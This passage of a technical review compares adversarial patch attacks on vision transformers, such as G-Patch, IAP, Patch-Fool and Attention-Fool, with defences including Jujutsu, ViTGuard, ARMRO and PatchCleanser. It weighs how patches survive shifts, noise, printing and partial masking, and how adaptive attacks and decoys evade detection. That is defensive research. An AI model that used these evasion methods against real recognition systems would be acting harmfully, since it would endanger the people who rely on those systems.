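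Misalignment also does little harm to the attack if the attacker plans for it. When Gu and colleagues optimised a 16-pixel patch at a fixed, randomly chosen unaligned position, the fooling rate on DeiT-small was 47.9%, compared with 61.5% for an aligned patch. An unaligned patch usually spreads over four squares and controls only part of each. Poor alignment accounts for this loss of about 14 points, while the much larger loss after a shift comes from moving the patch away from where the attacker optimised it.

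Changing the image around the patch reduces the attack's success nearly as much. On a different image, the 16-pixel patch fooled DeiT-small 2.1% of the time and ResNet50 3.5%. The 112-pixel patch fooled them 13.4% and 8.1% of the time, somewhat above the baseline. Moving the 16-pixel patch to another model gave success rates of 0.3% or less, except on DeiT-tiny, where they were about 2%.

### Why distance matters even on the grid

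A patch that moves by a whole number of tokens keeps its pixels in the same places within each token. But the model adds different position embeddings to those pixels' new tokens, and the patch covers a different part of the image. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar position embeddings, which may be why the patch kept more of its effect after moving 16 pixels than after moving 64.

Fu and colleagues saw the same trend with Patch-Fool, the attack on a single high-attention token. For each of 128 images, they optimised an attack for the central square and then applied it to each of the other squares in turn. On DeiT-B and DeiT-S, the attack still reduced accuracy noticeably when moved to a nearby square, but it transferred poorly to distant ones.

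This test may exaggerate the effect of distance. Fu and colleagues define the attack as adding changes to the pixels already in the square instead of replacing them. If they moved only those changes, the patch had different pixels at each new position, and the difference would usually be greater far from the centre, where the picture looks less like the original square.

### G-Patch, an attack trained to work anywhere

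A printed patch will almost never line up with the token grid, because even if nothing else varied, only one of 256 possible offsets would align it. Shao designed G-Patch for this situation, training it with patches at random positions. A generator with five convolutional layers learns to raise the probability that the attacked model assigns to the target label. Shao calls this setup GAN-like, after generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, but the attacked model in G-Patch never changes.

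For an 80-pixel patch, the procedure allows 21,025 positions, of which only 100 line up with the grid. The attack therefore can't depend on alignment. Shao reports these targeted success rates, in percent, with ViT-L a larger version of ViT-B:

| Patch side (pixels) | Share of the image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4.6% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 59.5 |
| 64 | 8.2% | 69.6 | 64.3 | 96.8 |
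| 80 | 12.8% | 97.1 | 88.7 | 99.6 |

G-Patch has to be larger to work at any position, though part of the extra size is needed because it also has to work on any image. The 48-pixel patch has the area of nine tokens and almost always fails on ViT-B/16, while Gu and colleagues forced a chosen label on DeiT-small in 24.9% of cases with a patch the size of a single token. Shao describes the successful patches as about 10% of the image, but the one that succeeds more than 90% of the time on ViT-B/16 covers nearly 13%.

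Swin's weakness is surprising, given that Gu and colleagues found it about as robust as convolutional networks. Shao attributes the weakness to Swin's greater use of low-level features. It may also arise because a standard Swin cuts the image into squares 4 pixels wide, so an attacker has to cover only 16 possible offsets, rather than the 256 that squares 16 pixels wide would give.

It is also unclear how much the generator contributes. *Designing Physical-World Universal Attacks on Vision Transformers*, a later presentation of G-Patch, justifies the extra network on the grounds that an attack for random locations is difficult to learn. But Brown and colleagues had already optimised pixels directly over random positions, and Shao doesn't compare the two methods on a ViT, so the random positions may have been enough without the generator.

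Researchers disagree about whether G-Patches work on models other than the one they were made for. Shao says that they transfer poorly and notes that the patches for Swin and ViT look different. In a poster on patch attacks, Noselidze reports that they transferred consistently, especially between models of the same family, and that training on a mixture of ViTs and convolutional networks improved transfer between families.

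### Colour, brightness and noise

Shao ran his colour, brightness and noise tests on the 80-pixel G-Patch. Tinting the patch by adding a constant to some colour channels had little effect. On ViT-B/16 the success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.9% with one tint and 90.7% with another, and on Swin it stayed within one percentage point of 99.6%. He concludes that the patch does not rely on colour, but the test is too mild to show that. The patch used values from 0 to 0.8, so the added constant could be at most 0.2 without exceeding the maximum of 1. Turning the patch grey or swapping its channels would be a harder test.

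Limiting the patch's brightness weakened the attack more. With only half the usual range of values, the patch kept over 80% of its success rate on ViT-B/16, and Swin was even easier to fool. The generator was trained under this limit, so the result doesn't show what happens when a defender dims a finished patch.

Shao added random noise to the patch at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the patch's power, and the attack succeeded on 83.4%, 81.6%, 69.1% and 56.2% of images respectively. The highest level is a heavy disturbance, with a typical noise value 63% as large as the typical patch value. Shao prints the same four success rates for ViT-B/16 and Swin. At least one row is probably a copying error, and there is no way to tell which model the figures describe.

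If they are right for either model, random noise weakens the patch much less than the visible damage suggests. Each token is a weighted sum of 768 pixel values. The noise's independent errors partly cancel in that sum, whereas the attacker chose the patch's values to add up.

There is little direct evidence on how blur affects patch attacks on ViT classifiers, and the main tests of blur and compression used patches aimed at robot policies. The closest evidence comes from ODDR, which restores accuracy by simplifying the suspicious region. This suggests that the patches it was tested on depended on fine detail. A G-Patch tolerates random offsets, which suggests that its pattern is coarser and might survive blur better, but nobody seems to have tested this.

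### Paper, pose and folds

Printing combines several of these changes. *AdvScene* (2026) lists printing, camera capture, viewpoint, distance, lighting and sensor noise among the changes a physical patch must survive. Attackers prepare for them by training the patch under transformations, and often keep it smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. That penalty should also help against blur and small shifts, for the reason given above.

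Shao printed G-Patches on A4 paper with a laser printer, placed them beside objects and photographed the scenes with a phone. The photographs cover indoor and outdoor light, different distances, tilted cameras and bent paper, and the patches fool ViT-B/16 in the examples he shows. He gives no success rate or number of attempts, so the test shows that a printed patch can fool a ViT but not how often.

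More recently, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025, *Vision Transformers*) tested a wider range of distortions, but only in simulation. They adapted a method for hiding people from convolutional detectors. They fine-tuned four ViTs to decide whether a picture contains a person, and optimised patches to make the models miss people. During training they rotated, resized, sheared and brightened the patches, added noise, and bent them along simulated creases like those in clothing.

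The patches made a ViT pre-trained on the large ImageNet-21k collection miss 40.04% of the people, and one pre-trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k miss 66.40%. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, missed 99.97%, and the newer DINOv3 missed 65.17%. Cools and colleagues optimised patches separately for each ViT instead of reusing finished ones. They therefore transferred the method from convolutional networks to ViTs, although they present the result as a transfer of the patches themselves.

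The rates are also hard to attribute to the adversarial pattern. Each patch took up 30–60% of the image, and the images were crops around a person or object, so an opaque square of that size could hide most of a person whatever was printed on it. Cools and colleagues did not compare the patches with random noise, which they leave for future work. DINOv3's result has a further problem, because one table implies that the model missed 31% of people before any attack, while another gives its accuracy without a patch as 94.2%.

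They printed nothing, and they did not measure the effect of creases separately. Their results show that patches trained with simulated folds can succeed, but not how deep a fold must be to stop one. For such questions, *AdvScene* describes a better design, which keeps one finished patch fixed in a reconstructed scene and changes the viewpoint in controlled steps.

### What a defender can change without finding the patch

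A defender can shift, tint, blur or add noise to the whole image without knowing where the patch is, whereas covering the patch requires some idea of its location. Whether these changes help depends largely on which ones the attacker trained the patch to withstand. The table compares the published lists of changes used in training for three attacks already described and for *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which puts patches along the edges of traffic signs. A dash means the change is not on the attack's published list.

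| Change during training | Adversarial Patch | G-Patch | Cools and colleagues | *The Outline of Deception* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | random | random | random | – |
| Rotation | yes | – | up to 20° | up to 15° |
| Size | yes | – | 25–125% | 90–110% |
| Brightness | – | – | ±0.1 | 80–120% |
| Contrast | – | – | 80–120% | 90–110% |
| Added noise | – | – | yes | – |
| Creases | – | – | yes | – |
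| Missing pieces | – | – | – | – |

The easiest treatment is to shift the whole image by a few pixels before the model cuts it into squares. This should barely reduce accuracy on clean images, since nothing in an ordinary photograph depends on where the grid falls. It should be very effective against per-image patches such as those of Gu and colleagues, although they moved the patch over a still image rather than shifting the whole image. The defender would have to choose the shift at random, because an attacker could optimise the patch for a fixed shift. Shifting should do almost nothing against G-Patch, because its 97.1% success rate is already an average over random positions.

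Noise and blur degrade the picture more when the defender applies them to the whole image instead of just the patch. Shao added noise only to the patch, and even the heaviest noise left the attack working more than half the time. Noise that strong over a whole photograph would obscure the object too. Tinting does not harm the picture, but in Shao's mild test it did not weaken the attack either.

G-Patch has the shortest list, yet it tolerated tints and noise that its generator was not trained on. Gaps in an attacker's list are therefore only a hint about which changes will work against the patch. Missing pieces are the only change absent from all four lists, though Cheng and colleagues trained DePatch with them.

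## Which attack methods are easiest for a defender to disable?

A defence that treats only part of an image has to find the patch and then damage it enough to stop the attack. An attack can therefore beat the defence by escaping detection or by surviving the damage. Most published tests report only how often the attack succeeds once the defence has finished, which mixes the two. If the defence finds the patch in a fraction d of images, the overall success rate is

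$$\text{ASR}=(1-d)\,s_{\text{missed}}+d\,s_{\text{found}}$$

where s_missed is the success rate when the defence overlooks the patch, and s_found is the rate after the defence has altered it. Suppose an attack always succeeds without a defence and succeeds half the time with one. The defence may be finding half of the patches and destroying every one it finds. It may also be finding all of them and failing to destroy half. Chen and colleagues' test of Jujutsu is an exception, because they recorded detection separately.

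### IAP, a patch designed to escape detection

IAP, the nearly invisible patch by Dutta and Zhang, starts out as the original pixels of the image, so at first there is nothing to see. To choose where to put it, the method gives a score to every window that the patch could fill. For a window with its top left corner at (i, j), the score is

$$G(i,j)=\sum_{k,l}J(i+k,\,j+l)\,\big[\sigma(i+k,\,j+l)+\lambda\big]$$

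The GradCAM map J is high where the image supports the correct label. The texture term σ is high where neighbouring pixels differ, and λ is a small constant. The best window matters to the model and has enough texture to hide changes. People easily notice changes along straight edges, so σ uses the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation. A vertical edge, for example, has a low σ because it varies only horizontally.

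The attack then raises the probability of the target label, lowers that of the correct label, and penalises changes in smooth areas more than changes in textured ones. At each step, it averages the gradient over the three colour channels to get ḡ and rescales the pixel δ:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta\,\big[1-\eta\,\bar g\,(\sigma+\lambda)\big]$$

Here η is the step size. The attack multiplies red, green and blue by the same factor, so the pixel gets lighter or darker but keeps its base colour. Textured pixels change the most. On the base-size Swin Transformer, the attack took 379 steps on average, or about 19 seconds per image.

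In a user study, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean images with attacked ones. They picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs for IAP and 94.5% for MPGD, a simpler attack. MPGD is an ordinary gradient attack confined to a square, and it changes no pixel by more than 16/255 (6% of the range).

IAP cannot make printed patches invisible, because the attacker has to know the exact pixels being modified. For their printed test, Dutta and Zhang started from a picture of a sticker instead. The printed patches caused a wrong label in 70% of cases on average, but the test used only five photographs of each of five objects.

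### Five attacks against six defences

Dutta and Zhang then tested IAP and four other attacks against six defences. All the tests used ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, not a ViT. Every patch measured 84 by 84 pixels, or 14% of the image, and the target label was "toaster". They made the patches before applying the defences, so the attacks were not adaptive.

| Defence | How it looks for the patch | What it does to the region |
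|---|---|---|
| Jedi | Looks for high local entropy, where pixel values are widely and evenly spread | Completes the marked area with an autoencoder and restores it |
| Jujutsu | Finds the region with the most influence on the prediction, then transplants it into other images | Fills it in with a generative network |
| SAC (Segment and Complete) | Uses a segmentation network trained to recognise patches | Extends the marked area to a full patch shape and removes it |
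| DW (digital watermarking) | Uses a saliency map, which shows where the prediction is most sensitive | Reconstructs it |
| DIFFender | Uses a diffusion model guided by text | Restores it with the diffusion model |
| DiffPAD | Compares the image with a version that a diffusion model rebuilt from a smaller copy | Fills it in with the diffusion model |

The next table gives the percentage of images that the model labelled "toaster" after each defence.

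| Attack | No defence | Jedi | Jujutsu | SAC | DW | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Patch | 99.1 | 46.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| LaVAN | 100.0 | 50.9 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| GDPA | 93.7 | 67.1 | 94.0 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 57.0 | 52.1 |
| MPGD | 97.8 | 68.2 | 95.1 | 11.6 | 79.0 | 95.7 | 92.1 |
| IAP | 99.5 | 78.6 | 99.8 | 100 | 89.8 | 99.8 | 98.6 |

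The attacks in this table can be compared fairly because the model, patch size and goal are the same throughout. Adversarial Patch, the universal patch by Brown and colleagues, was the easiest to stop under five of the six defences and within 0.1 points of the easiest under DW. IAP was the hardest to stop under all six. The five attacks rank in the same order under every defence except DW.

Ranking the patches by visibility gives almost the same order. Dutta and Zhang measured visibility with LPIPS, a distance between images based on the features of a neural network. On ResNet-50, the distance between the patch and the pixels it replaced was 0.78 for LaVAN, 0.74 for Adversarial Patch, 0.57 for GDPA, 0.24 for MPGD and 0.12 for IAP. The experiment therefore seems to measure mainly how easy the patches are to find. GDPA's place in the order also depends on the researchers' choice to make its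 patches partly transparent.

The attacks differ most clearly under SAC, which reduced four of them to 11.6% or less but had no effect on IAP. SAC is designed to remove the whole patch once it recognises one, so its results are little evidence of how well any of these attacks survives partial damage.

IAP could well be fragile once a defender has found it, because its changes are mostly subtle and leave less to destroy. Jedi was the most effective of the six defences against it, possibly because IAP places its patch in textured areas, which tend to have high entropy. Jedi may have altered the right part of the image without detecting the attack.

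### Why Adversarial Patch drops to 46.8% under Jedi and 0.0% under Jujutsu

Dutta and Zhang don't explain this difference, but the way the two defences work may explain it. Jujutsu searches for a region that strongly influences the prediction and produces the same label when placed in other images. Adversarial Patch is designed to create patches that do both.

The GDPA results support this explanation. DW, which also relies on the model's sensitivity, reduced GDPA's success rate to 1.3%, so it probably located the patches easily. Under Jujutsu, GDPA succeeded 94.0% of the time, about the same as with no defence. Jujutsu probably found the region but classified it as harmless, because a partly transparent pattern made for one image doesn't make the model give another image the same label.

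LaVAN patches are also made for one image, yet Jujutsu stopped nearly all of them. LaVAN's pixels are unrestricted, and a patch covering 14% of the image may be strong enough to dominate other images too. It is less clear why DW did so much worse against LaVAN. Karmon and colleagues, who designed LaVAN, disputed the idea that patches work by attracting the classifier's attention, and a saliency map may not mark the whole patch.

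Jedi looks for patches by the entropy of the pixels, without measuring their effect on the model. Gravel and foliage can also have high entropy, so Jedi has to be selective and may mark only part of a patch. If it then fills in that part from its surroundings, it may rebuild some of the attack. This seems to have happened when Chen and colleagues' generative network filled in only a quarter of the pixels.

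Many of the 46.8% of patches that succeeded against Jedi may have survived partial alteration. But the success rate would be the same if Jedi had missed those patches completely and destroyed all the others, so the published rates are compatible with either explanation.

Jujutsu's 0.0% also sounds better than it is, because a model that never answers "toaster" may still give other wrong labels.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared defences on a ViT, but only against Adversarial Patch. With a 40-pixel patch, they report accuracy of 70.6% under Jedi, 74.3% under ODDR and 78.8% under their own STRAP-ViT. At most 29.4% of the images could therefore have received the target label under Jedi, well below the 46.8% on ResNet-50. But the patch covered only 3% of the image, compared with 14% in the ResNet-50 test, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the ViT. Results for the same defence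 also vary between papers. The ODDR paper, which Chattopadhyay co-wrote, reported 83.1% against an attack of the same name on ViT-B/16.

The other ResNet-50 results carry over to ViTs to different degrees. Jedi, SAC and DiffPAD inspect pixels, so they should find a given patch equally well whichever model it targets, although attackers optimise different patches for different models. Jujutsu and DW depend on the sensitivity of the model they protect. When Dutta and Zhang attacked Swin-B with IAP, the point with the most influence on the prediction lay outside the patch in 81.3% of images, compared with 53.7% for ResNet-50. A defence that searches for that point would probably do even worse on Swin-B.

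### Why capturing attention makes a patch easier to find

An attack that captures attention has to give the patch's token a much higher score than the other tokens. A higher score gives the attacker more control over the prediction, but it also makes the token stand out to a defender who can read the model's attention weights. *Corrupting Attention* points out that Attention-Fool, Patch-Fool and LQA (a similar attack on object detectors) all redirect attention toward a token introduced by a visible, localised patch.

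These attacks don't need the patch to be in a particular position. Lovisotto and colleagues found that Attention-Fool worked about as well in the centre of the image as in the corner. A defender therefore can't guess the patch's location from the image content, but the attention weights can reveal it in either place. Gu and colleagues found that a ViT's attention tends to ignore naturally corrupted squares and shift toward adversarial ones, so dirt and similar damage should cause fewer false alarms than attention sinks in clean images.

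Some patches can be detected before they capture any attention. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that universal patches usually give tokens in the first layers an unusually large norm (overall size), and that these tokens then attract abnormal attention. Normalisation should prevent size alone from raising the attention score, but a very large token could outweigh its position code and keep its content through several layers.

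### ARMRO and ViTGuard

Liu and colleagues used the attention trace to build ARMRO, a defence for ViTs. ARMRO selects the tokens with the highest attention in the few layers where patches become active, typically in the middle of the model, and replaces the corresponding image squares with the average of the input. They report that it detects more than 95% of adversarial patches.

A model may still fail to recover the correct label even when the detection rate is high. Suppose an attack uses four separate squares and the defence has an independent 95% chance of finding each one. It would find all four in only 81% of images. In another 17%, it would miss exactly one, and the outcome would depend on how much harm that square could do alone.

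*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that hides a random half of the image's squares and reconstructs them with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to predict missing parts of clean images. The defence then runs the original and the reconstruction through the ViT and compares their class tokens, as well as how each class token distributes its attention. If either difference exceeds a threshold, it rejects the image.

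If the attack occupies four squares, hiding half of the image once would miss all four about 6% of the time. For patch attacks, Sun and colleagues therefore ran the autoencoder twice so that it reconstructed the whole image. ViTGuard detects attacks without having to recover the correct label, so its results measure how easy the attacks are to detect rather than how much damage they survive.

The researchers attacked a base-size ViT by changing four of its 196 squares, with no limit on the pixel values. They used small photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, enlarged to 224 pixels. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent, then the detection scores for Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool. A detection score is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

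| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, Patch-Fool | Accuracy, Attention-Fool | Score, attention detector | Score, class token detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 29.0 | 25.5 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.9 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 85.0 | 15.1 | 13.3 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.76 |

Attention-Fool did slightly more damage than Patch-Fool on every dataset, and the two were about equally easy to detect. The attention detector was more reliable than the class token detector, as expected, since both attacks are designed to manipulate attention. The class token detector may have scored low on Tiny-ImageNet because ViTGuard compared the class tokens after the second layer on that dataset, before the patch had much influence on them.

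Sun and colleagues also ran ViTGuard and ARMRO themselves to compare them. They set ViTGuard to reject 1% of clean images and had ARMRO replace the five squares with the highest attention. On the two CIFAR datasets, the fooling rates for Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool were below 1% with ViTGuard and between 3.9% and 9.8% with ARMRO.

These rates measure different things. ViTGuard's fooling rate is the percentage of attacked images that it fails to reject. The paper defines ARMRO's rate as the percentage of attacked images that the model classifies correctly, but this must be a mistake, because a low rate would then mean that ARMRO had failed. The researchers presumably counted incorrect classifications. If so, ARMRO had the harder task, since it had to restore the correct label, while ViTGuard only had to reject the image.

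On that reading, ARMRO restored the correct label in more than 90% of attacks by altering under 3% of the image. This is good evidence that a defender can disable attention-based patches on a ViT after finding them, but not evidence about partial alteration, because five replaced squares are enough to cover all four attacked ones. The researchers do not say how often ARMRO replaced only some of the four.

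Conditions in these tests also favoured the defenders. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so after enlargement to 224 pixels, each 16-pixel square has the detail of about five original pixels. An adversarial square with 256 freely chosen pixels is bound to stand out. The attacks were weaker than they could have been. Accuracy fell below 0.1% when Fu and colleagues attacked four tokens of DeiT-B on ImageNet, but stayed between 5.7% and 29.0% in Sun and colleagues' tests.

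The attention trace is also less reliable on other architectures. Against Patch-Fool on Tiny-ImageNet, the attention detector's score fell from 0.99 on the standard ViT to 0.90 on DeiT and 0.69 on CaiT, a variant that adds the class token only in its later layers. The class token detector scored higher on both, with 1.00 on DeiT and 0.90 on CaiT. An attacker can also add a decoy that draws the defender's attention-based search away from the real patch.

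These comparisons include no results for ARMRO or ViTGuard against Adversarial Patch, LaVAN or IAP. Another of ViTGuard's tests suggests that it might do well against IAP. On CIFAR-10, it detected a standard attack that changed pixels across the whole image by at most 3% of their range, with scores of 1.00 and 0.98. Faint changes are therefore not enough to evade a detector that compares an image with its reconstruction. A detector based on the image's overall pixel statistics scored 0.98 against the same attack but only 0.56 against Patch-Fool, probably because Patch-Fool leaves 98% of the image unchanged.

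### What is known about each attack

The table below brings together the evidence on detection with the results on damage from earlier sections.

| Attack | What gives it away | Survival under partial damage | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Patch | Strong influence on the prediction; the label follows the patch to other images | Similar universal patches almost never produced the target label after Chen and colleagues blanked half their pixels | Direct, but from convolutional networks |
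| LaVAN | Dense, unrestricted noise | No test with a known share altered | Weak |
| GDPA | Strong influence on the prediction, even when partly transparent | No test with a known share altered | Weak |
| RP2 | Stickers that contrast with the sign | Covering one sticker leaves the others intact, but their remaining effect is unknown | Very weak; most of the reported ViT results duplicate those for GDPA |
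| G-Patch | Large size, at about 8–13% of the image | Tolerates shifts, mild tints and strong noise; no test with pieces missing | Direct for these changes, but the noise results may belong to either of two models |
| IAP | Very little that people can see; possibly its textured location | Unknown | None |
| Patch-Fool | High attention on the attacked tokens | Restoring 41% of a one-token patch should leave DeiT-S at least about 27% accurate | Indirect, from patches optimised with fewer pixels |
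| Attention-Fool | High attention on the attacked token | On DETR, replacing the targeted token raised mAP from 2.1 to 48.9 | Direct, but from an object detector and with the token's location known |

The table does not support an overall ranking, because the tests behind it used different models, patch sizes and goals. Adversarial Patch was the easiest of five attacks to stop in Dutta and Zhang's comparison, which did not include Patch-Fool or Attention-Fool. Sun and colleagues found those two easy to detect but did not test Adversarial Patch.

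The STRAP-ViT results don't show which attacks are most sensitive to partial modification either, because ViT-B/16 with that defence on was about equally accurate against Adversarial Patch, LaVAN and GDPA. At each patch size on ImageNet, the accuracies differed by no more than 2.4 percentage points.

An experimenter could measure survival separately from detection by telling the defender where each patch is and having it alter the same share of every patch. IAP might do much worse in this test than it did against the six defences, because being hard to find would no longer help it. Attention-Fool might survive or fail, depending on whether the altered share included the token that captures attention.

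## Does partial alteration still work against an attacker who expects it?

In nearly all the tests described so far, someone made a patch and then put it through a defence, so the attacker had no chance to respond. An attacker who knows the defence can include it in the optimisation and look for a patch that still works afterwards. Salman, Jain and colleagues note in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that stronger, adaptive attacks have broken several defences that had seemed effective.

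### Why ready-made patches are a weak test

Attackers easily broke two early defences, digital watermarking (DW in the ResNet-50 comparison) and local gradient smoothing, once they took the defences' processing steps into account, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*. Local gradient smoothing still does well against attacks that aren't adapted to it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that it gave a ViT 70.6% accuracy against a ready-made 40-pixel Adversarial Patch, about eight points below their own STRAP-ViT.

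Detectors trained on known patches can fail on new ones even if the attacker isn't trying to evade them. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tests classifiers that distinguish patched images from clean ones. Classifiers using features from VGG16, a convolutional network, detected patches seen in training almost perfectly but did much worse on unseen ones. Those using ViT features did better on unseen patches than those using VGG16 features.

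An adaptive test can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because a failed attack shows only that one search failed. Some defences distort the gradients that the attacker follows, so the search misses a patch that would work. Jain (2024) recalls that many defences seemed strong because of this effect, and suggests that rounding errors in very small numbers make it worse in ViTs.

### STRAP-ViT's adaptive test

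STRAP-ViT alters the tokens that look least like those of clean images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried to make a patch look ordinary by requiring its divergence score to stay below the highest score of any token in the clean image. They also tried to make it survive alteration by training it over all the operations that the defence might apply. The resulting patches lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline.

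Those patches did far less damage than ordinary patches do to an undefended model, but more than ready-made patches did against the same defence. On ViT-B/16 with ImageNet, the most damaging ready-made patch left accuracy 4.4 points below the clean baseline. A loss of 15 points would be more than three times as large. The comparison is rough because the researchers don't give the model, dataset or patch size for the adaptive test, or say whether the 15% means percentage points.

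Requiring the patch to look ordinary may have weakened the attack while doing little to help it evade the defence. If all of a patch's tokens scored just below the highest-scoring clean token, they would still rank directly after it, and with K = 8 the defence would alter seven of them. The attack, as described, also measures how much the patch diverges from the rest of the image, whereas the defence compares each token with the same position in clean images, so the attacker may have been optimising the wrong quantity.

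The main omission in STRAP-ViT's evaluation is that it did not train patches to work with parts missing. Training over the defence's operations helps a patch survive changes to its tokens, but STRAP-ViT changes only some of them, so an attacker could train the patch to succeed with the remaining tokens alone. Cheng and colleagues' DePatch trained patches with random blocks missing, which made them far more durable on object detectors without weakening the intact patch.

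The patches tested against STRAP-ViT have room for such redundancy. Even if the defence alters eight tokens that all lie entirely under a 50×50-pixel patch, about 450 of the attacker's pixels remain, almost enough to fill two token-sized squares. Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small on 95.4% of images with two such squares. They optimised the squares for each image and aligned them with the token grid, so their result shows that an area of about this size can hold an effective attack, but not that a leftover strip would be as effective. Still, no evidence supports the claim that altering half of a patch is enough against an attacker who trains the patch to survive it.

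### When attention points to the wrong place

Defences such as ARMRO choose what to alter by looking for tokens with unusually high attention. *Adversarial Decoys* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo, 2026) shows that this choice can be wrong. In ImageNet experiments across several ViT architectures and attacks, a separate region drew high attention away from the harmful one, and much of the attack's effect remained.

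A defender who alters the highest-attention squares of such an image may change many squares and still leave the real patch untouched. The result fits the earlier evidence on attention sinks, which can draw a lot of attention but have little effect.

High attention alone is an unreliable guide to which region to alter, but it can still be a useful clue. It worked well in Sun and colleagues' tests, where the attacks were built to capture attention and the attackers did nothing to hide that. A decoy also takes up space in the image, and a defender might find it by its appearance.

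### Hiding the whole patch without finding it

Certified defences don't depend on partial damage because they produce many versions of the image, each with different parts hidden, and ensure that at least one contains none of the patch. The defender needs an upper limit on the patch's size, but not its location.

*PatchCleanser* describes a way to do this for any classifier. It slides a square mask across the image in fixed steps. For an image n pixels wide, a patch up to p pixels wide and k masks along each axis, the step s and mask width m are

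$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per axis, 193 divided by 6 is about 32.2, so the step is 33 pixels and the mask is 64 pixels wide. Along each axis, the masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last step is shorter so that the final mask ends at the edge of the image. Combining both axes gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image, or four times the area of the patch.

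Neighbouring masks overlap just enough that one of the 36 masks always hides the whole patch. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, the last pixel under the first mask. A patch that starts at pixel 33 starts where the second mask does, so the second mask covers it. The same holds horizontally and vertically.

### The two-round agreement rule

Hiding the patch in one version is not enough, because the defender doesn't know which version that is. Suppose the picture shows a dog and the patch makes the model answer "toaster". Most of the 36 masked images may produce "toaster", while the one that hides the patch produces "dog". PatchCleanser decides between them as follows:

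1. It classifies all 36 masked images. If they all give the same label, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each image whose label differs from the majority, keeps its mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If all of these two-mask images give the same label as before, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

The rule always returns the correct label if the model classifies the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. A wrong label can't be unanimous in the first round, because the mask that hides the patch produces the correct label. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and produces the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the correct label is in the minority and passes the second round before the rule reaches step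 3.

To certify a test image, the researchers therefore need only the clean version and its true label, and don't have to generate any patches. There are 666 ways to apply one or two of the 36 masks, and the image is certified if the model classifies it correctly every time. The certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that pass, so a user can't tell from it whether a particular new photograph is safe.

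### Can one round be enough?

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the second round by using smaller masks placed more densely, so that six of them hide the patch wherever it is. If all the masked images give the same label, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly six times, it returns that one. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

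The paper's theorems prove that enough masks hide the patch, but not that this vote always finds the correct label. Partial alteration can upset the vote because a mask that covers nine tenths of the patch may also restore the correct label, which would then appear more than six times. If no other label appears exactly six times, CertMask falls back on the most common label, which the attacker may control.

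A different voting rule would not solve the problem. Suppose the six masks over one place produce "dog", the six over another produce "cat", and all the rest produce "toaster". The image could show a dog with a patch in the first place or a cat with a patch in the second. PatchCleanser's proof assumes that the attacker can control the label whenever any of the patch is visible. Under that assumption, the labels from one round are not enough to distinguish the two cases, which is why PatchCleanser needs a second round. CertMask's reported accuracies may therefore reflect a weaker condition than a guarantee against every patch.

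The claimed gain in speed is also uncertain. Lyu and colleagues note that CertMask's number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with its square. But CertMask uses far more masks. For a 32-pixel patch and CertMask's 48-pixel masks, the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser makes 36 predictions when the first round is unanimous, as it usually is for clean images, and at most 1,296 otherwise. Lyu and colleagues do not report run times.

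### Warning the user instead of recovering the label

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) has an easier goal, which is to warn the user when a prediction might be unsafe. It runs a ViT many times on the same image, each time blocking attention to a different group of tokens, which has the same effect as deleting them. It works on an ordinary trained ViT without further training.

A 32-pixel patch that isn't aligned with the grid can touch three squares in each direction, so the defence has to block at least three by three tokens at a time. Moving that block one square at a time over the whole grid would take 144 runs, though larger blocks would need fewer. PatchCensor verifies a prediction only if every run gives the same label as the unblocked model. At least one run blocks the whole patch, so if that run gives the correct label, a patch that changes the model's answer must cause a disagreement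 and trigger a warning.

For patches covering 2% of the image, PatchCensor's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 67.1%, and its clean accuracy is 81.8%, the same as the undefended model's. Clean accuracy counts correct labels whether or not the defence verifies them, so the gap between the two figures means that about 15% of clean images get the correct label with a needless warning. An attacker can also trigger warnings on purpose, which may be enough to disrupt a system with no person to take over.

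### Voting over narrow strips

Smoothed ViTs hide almost everything. Salman and colleagues show the model one vertical strip of the image at a time, 19 pixels wide, and hide the rest. A 224-pixel image has 224 such strips, including those that wrap around the edge, and the label that wins the most strips becomes the prediction. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most Δ = m + b − 1 strips of width b. The prediction is certified if the number of votes n_c for the winning label c satisfies

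$$n_c>\max_{c'\neq c}n_{c'}+2\Delta$$

The factor of two is needed because each strip the attacker controls can move a vote from the winner to a rival, narrowing the lead by two. A 32-pixel patch can touch 50 strips, so the winner needs a lead of more than 100 votes out of 224.

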